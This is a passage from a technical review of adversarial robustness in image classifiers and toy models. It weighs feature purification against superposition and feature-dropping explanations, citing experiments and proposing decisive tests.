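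In the proof, each layer can multiply by the covariance Σ of the examples once more, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust weights are such a combination, with as many terms as there are different variances among the directions that contribute to μ. The theorem therefore requires at least that many layers, although two layers came close to the best possible error in a simulation with ten variances.

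In this setting, adversarial training teaches the network how to weight features that differ from task to task, rather than purifying its neurons. For any fixed set of examples, the simplified transformer is also a linear classifier of the new input. On sparse coding data, it would therefore fail at ℓ2 radii slightly above order 1/√d, regardless of how many layers it had.

Ordinary transformers don't have this restriction, because their attention is non-linear. Kumano trained six-layer versions on image tasks and tested them on classes they hadn't seen. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The theorems don't cover these networks, so it isn't known whether the networks became more robust by reweighting features or by learning different ones.

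## Measurements of feature purification in trained networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the purification principle on image classifiers in the 2020 paper that introduced it. Their measurements fit the claim that adversarial training changes only a small part of each feature, but don't establish that this part is a dense mixture. Later researchers have proposed another source of vulnerability, that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

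### Accuracy after clean and adversarial training

For *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: AlexNet, an early design with large first-layer filters, and ResNets with 16 and 34 layers. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent in both norms, adding Gaussian noise to the images in the ℓ2 attacks. The table gives ResNet-34's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly under attack, with its clean accuracy in brackets.

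| Training | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 42.3% (64.3%) |
| Adversarial, from clean-trained weights | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) | 60.0% (79.2%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The theorem on adversarial training requires starting from weights trained on clean data, and in practice doing so evidently does no harm. This is only weak evidence for purification, because adversarial training could produce the same results by replacing every feature.

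The clean accuracies fit the theory less well. In the sparse coding model, the adversarially trained network has almost no robust error, and therefore almost no clean error. ResNet-34 lost 20 percentage points of clean accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, so adversarial training probably did more than remove a useless component.

### Weights before and after adversarial training

Allen-Zhu and Li tested feature purification more directly by computing the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, in AlexNet and ResNet-34. For most neurons this cosine was large, while the cosines with the random starting weights and with other neurons were small, as the principle requires. During adversarial training, ResNet-34's robust accuracy against the stronger ℓ2 attack rose from 0% to more than 42%.

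Cosines of around 0.8 are too large to be due to chance. A filter in AlexNet's first layer has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights, and two random filters of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.05.

Deeper layers are harder to compare, because a neuron's weights mean something different once the layers before it have changed. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li picked a layer of ResNet-34 and trained the network in three stages:

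1. They adversarially trained the whole network for 50 epochs.
2. They froze every layer before the chosen one, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained those on clean images for 50 epochs.
3. They adversarially trained the same unfrozen layers.

They showed results for nine choices of layer, from the 9th to the 29th of the network's 31 convolutional layers. After the second stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, found that a robust network kept most of its robustness when they retrained only its last layer on clean images. The two experiments used different attacks, but they suggest that a few clean-trained convolutional layers can make a network vulnerable when a clean-trained output layer does not.

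In the third stage, the chosen layer's neurons kept most of what they had learned from clean images, and the network became robust again. However, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped this stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first stage, usually in fewer than 50 epochs. They explain that weight decay would otherwise keep changing individual neurons, and that two neurons could swap places. The experiment therefore shows that small weight changes are enough for robustness, but not that longer adversarial training makes only small changes.

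A useful control would have been to continue clean training for the same number of steps and measure how far the weights moved. Without this control, the short training time could explain some of the similarity.

### Whether the perturbations are dense

To study the changed component, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many features it takes to build up an image or a perturbation. They used the Lasso, a standard method for finding sparse combinations. For an image x and a matrix W whose columns are a network's first-layer features, the Lasso chooses coefficients y that

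minimise ‖Wy − x‖₂² + λ‖y‖₁.

A larger λ forces more coefficients to zero but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a range of values of λ on 100 images, using features from random, clean-trained and adversarially trained networks. At the same reconstruction accuracy, the adversarially trained features needed the fewest non-zero coefficients. In the AlexNet examples, at most 4.05% of the coefficients were non-zero on average.

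When they then reconstructed perturbations from the same adversarially trained features, perturbations that fool a clean-trained network needed many more features than perturbations that fool an adversarially trained one. The features could still represent the perturbations that fool the clean-trained network, since the reconstruction error could be made almost zero.

Both results agree with the theory, in which the best attack on a clean-trained network spreads over nearly all the hidden directions. But representing random noise would also take many features, so the number of features doesn't by itself show that an attack exploits a mixture left by gradient descent. The Lasso test doesn't measure the theory's more specific prediction that one direction, determined by the data and the labels, weakens every neuron.

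Pictures of individual features look similar to what purification should produce. Allen-Zhu and Li started from a random image and changed it in 2,000 gradient steps to increase one neuron's response. For neurons in deep layers of adversarially trained networks, this often produced recognisable content, such as a car, while clean-trained networks gave much noisier images. The contrast was stronger when adversarial training used a stronger attack. These pictures are harder to interpret than the cosines because they depend on all the earlier layers as well as the chosen neuron.

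### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2020

Adversarially trained networks have become much more robust since these experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. A network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, and a clean-trained network has 0%.

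The leading model is a very large ResNet from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Extra data also helps smaller networks. The best robust accuracy among 18-layer networks is 52.5% without it and 58.5% with 100 million synthetic images.

The leaderboard had no new record in 2025 or the first half of 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their clean accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of clean-trained networks with the same or a similar design.

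Higher figures exist, but they are not directly comparable. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.3% against AutoAttack but 73.1% against a stronger attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a classifier to the leading model and reported 76.4%, compared with 74.1% for the unmodified model in the same test. The classifier compares an image's features with an average for each class, and its answer also depends on which other images it processes at the same time. Wang used only a quarter of the test images and a different set of attacks.

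The evidence for purification comes from networks that were much less robust than today's best. Larger networks and more data could change how much of the improvement in robustness comes from purifying features rather than learning better ones.

### Features in superposition

Superposition, like dense mixtures, can make many tiny changes to an input add up inside a network. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature corresponding to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap.

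Suppose the features have directions vᵢ of length 1 and activations aᵢ, and the layer's output is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Measuring feature j along its own direction gives

⟨vⱼ, h⟩ = aⱼ + Σ_{i ≠ j} aᵢ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs if few features are active at once.

When a layer of 80 neurons represents 400 features, the root-mean-square overlap between two features is at least 0.1, however they are arranged. If four other features are active with size 1 and random signs, the interference with feature j is typically about 0.2. If an attacker then changes all 399 other features by 0.02 each, in the harmful directions, the interference changes by about 0.8, although the combined ℓ2 length of the changes is only 0.4. A change of the same length to feature j itself would change the measurement by 0.4.

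Dense mixtures have a similar effect but a different cause. Gradient descent creates them even when the hidden directions are orthogonal and there are more neurons than directions.

A real network may have both superposition and dense mixtures, and the two may respond differently to remedies. Adding neurons should relieve superposition by giving the features room to spread out, but it would not remove dense mixtures. Adversarial training can remove dense mixtures without losing any useful features. In a layer of fixed width, it can reduce superposition only by making the layer represent fewer features, though it can also rearrange the features so that their overlaps do less harm.

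### Superposition in small models

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the superposition account in August 2025, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Such a model learns to represent more features when its inputs are sparser, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the data. They trained 30 models, varying the probability that a feature is active from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each one with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, an arrangement in which the ReLU removes much of the interference.

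They also tested the reverse effect and found that, at a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In one comparison, the average overlap between features in a non-robust model was twice that in a robust one. Some robust models withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

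Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the models. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attacker.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classification task that avoids this problem. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of K classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This rule determines the correct label for every possible input, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

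Their linear network passes the input through m hidden units. With m = K, all 1,000 attack attempts at each tested radius failed. With fewer hidden units than classes, the class directions had to overlap and attacks succeeded. When the researchers kept m fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

The interference also determines what the attack looks like. If W_e is the matrix that maps inputs to hidden units, and w_s and w_t are the output weights of classes s and t, the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning s into t is

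δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Perturbations from projected gradient descent had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That isn't very surprising, because in a linear network this vector is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A more informative experiment kept one class's direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's evidence unchanged, so the attacker was using the overlaps.

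Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred. In the dense-mixture theory, transfer also comes from the training data, but the networks share a single direction determined by the labels.

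### Superposition in image classifiers

In real networks, researchers cannot set the amount of superposition directly. Stevinson and colleagues came close by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, they gave this layer between 2 and 10 units for the ten classes. They used the output weights to predict how an attack that changes the network's prediction from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight.

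The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10. Strong weight decay also raised the correlation in a network without a narrow layer, because it made the activations vary along fewer directions. Some correlation is expected, since both effects depend on the same output weights.

Attacks also succeeded with 10 units, where ten classes don't have to overlap, so forced overlap at the output can't be the networks' only weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary, and that its importance may vary between networks.

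Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, some with clean training and others against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, 3 or 5. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are harder to reconstruct when there are more features to capture.

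Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a layer's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis could test the causal link in only one direction because they had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and then measure robustness.

In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated an average of 126 dictionary directions. Projected gradient descent raised the average to 351, as expected if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. The one-step attack raised it only to 128.

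### More features after adversarial training

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, December 2025) found that adversarial training often does not reduce superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activation is shared among them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

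F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In small models where the true amount of superposition was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues then trained fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits and clothing images, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training of varying strength. Whether the effective number of features rose or fell depended on the task and on the size of the network. It rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

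In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose by up to a factor of four. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help with defence, and that networks without it have to lose some features. The trend with width in ResNet-18 is based on only four widths.

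This seems to contradict what Gorton and Lewis found in the same type of network. The difficulty of the task could explain the difference, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The measures also differ. The effective number of features can rise because a network uses its existing features more evenly, and reconstruction error doesn't count features. Bereska and colleagues caution that their numbers depend on the autoencoder and are useful mainly for comparing networks measured in the same way.

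Neither measure shows what happens to dense mixtures, because adversarial training could remove the mixture from every neuron while the number of features rises, falls or stays the same.

### Purifying features or dropping them

According to the purification principle, adversarial training does not remove the features that clean training has found. But *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) reports that small adversarially trained models leave out exactly the features designed to be fragile.

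The experiment uses the idea of a non-robust feature, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Such a feature predicts the label on clean inputs, but small perturbations can reverse it. Elimadi took the reconstruction model with 100 features and 20 hidden units and multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The strong features stand in for robust features and the weak ones for non-robust features. A feature counts as dropped if its column in W has length below 0.01.

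At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two sparsest levels, the clean-trained model kept all 100 features.

The chosen sizes make this result almost inevitable. An active weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The attack's radius was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on the sparsity. This is several times what an attacker needs to erase or imitate any weak feature, but it can change an active strong feature by less than a third. Ignoring all the weak features loses very little, because they contribute only about 0.3% of the input's average squared length.

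The sparse coding model contains no features of this kind. An active coefficient is at least 1/√k, which is larger than the attack radius in the theorem, and every hidden direction matters about equally for the label. Dropping a direction would reduce accuracy without making the network more robust, so it makes more sense to keep the feature and remove the mixture.

The two results are therefore compatible. Adversarial training may drop features that an attacker can erase and purify those too large to erase. Natural images probably contain both kinds. If some fragile features help classify clean images, dropping them would also explain why adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on those images. Purification alone does not explain this loss.

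The task also matters. A reconstruction model has to reproduce each feature separately, so it can drop a feature that does more harm than good. A classifier uses its features together to predict one label, and a fragile feature can still help in combination with others. Elimadi describes the model as only an approximation of the non-robust features found in classification.

"Feature" also has different meanings in the two papers. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for the weight vector of a neuron, while Elimadi uses it for one entry of the input, so dropping a feature in Elimadi's sense means setting one weight to zero in each of the 20 hidden units. That also changes only part of each neuron, but the part can be large. If a neuron gave equal weight to all 100 features and then lost 70 of them, the cosine between its old and new weights would be √0.3, or about 0.55, whereas the purification principle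 requires about 0.8.

Elimadi trained the clean and adversarial models separately, so the experiment shows which features adversarial training fails to learn or keep when it starts from scratch. The principle, however, is about networks that have already learned their features from clean data.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more with other features than the retained ones did, and suggests that this is partly why they were dropped. This is hard to judge because training had shrunk the dropped columns almost to zero before the calculation rescaled the weights, so their remaining direction may be largely accidental.

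Evidence from larger networks doesn't settle whether adversarial training purifies features. The high cosines in ResNet-34 suggest that its features were not replaced wholesale, but a neuron could lose many weak components and still have a cosine of 0.8. The increase in effective features in the deep layers of ResNet-18 shows that adversarial training does more there than drop features, though it could have dropped some and added others.

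### What a decisive test would measure

To test decisively whether the dense mixtures cause the vulnerability, one could remove them from a clean-trained network without any adversarial training, then measure its robust and clean accuracy. If they do, robust accuracy should rise sharply while clean accuracy hardly changes, and adding the same mixtures to an adversarially trained network should make it vulnerable again. As a control, one could remove random components of the same length, which should have much less effect.

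Feature purification is straightforward to measure on synthetic sparse data because the hidden directions are known. One can keep the few directions that each neuron has clearly learned and subtract everything else. The purified network provably has low loss under attack when d and k are very large. An experiment could check whether this holds at ordinary sizes, and whether adversarial training reaches a similar network.

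Measuring purification on images would first require choosing which directions count as pure. Taking them from an adversarially trained network would partly assume the result being tested. A sparse autoencoder trained on the clean network's activations would avoid this, but it can split one feature into several or miss weak ones. Allen-Zhu and Li add that in natural images, the harmful component may have structure beyond being dense.

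The test should also follow individual features through adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single autoencoder on both a clean-trained network and an adversarially trained one to match features between them. Researchers could then record whether each feature survives, how strong it is and how much of the surrounding mixture disappears.

Varying the width and the attack radius would help separate the explanations. If superposition is the main problem, clean-trained networks should become more robust as they get wider, at least while the number of features stays fixed. If adversarial training drops features that an attacker can erase, a larger radius should remove progressively stronger features. If adversarial training purifies features, the features should remain and the mixtures should shrink at every width.

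None of the experiments on trained networks has isolated the removal of dense mixtures as the cause of robustness. The layer-by-layer retraining in ResNet-34 comes closest, but adversarial training could change every weight in the unfrozen layers. Stevinson and colleagues isolated the effect of overlap by keeping one class direction orthogonal, but only in a small linear network. Purification can't be the only route to robustness, since the kernel machines tested in 2026 used features that training never changed and still withstood fairly large perturbations of small greyscale images.
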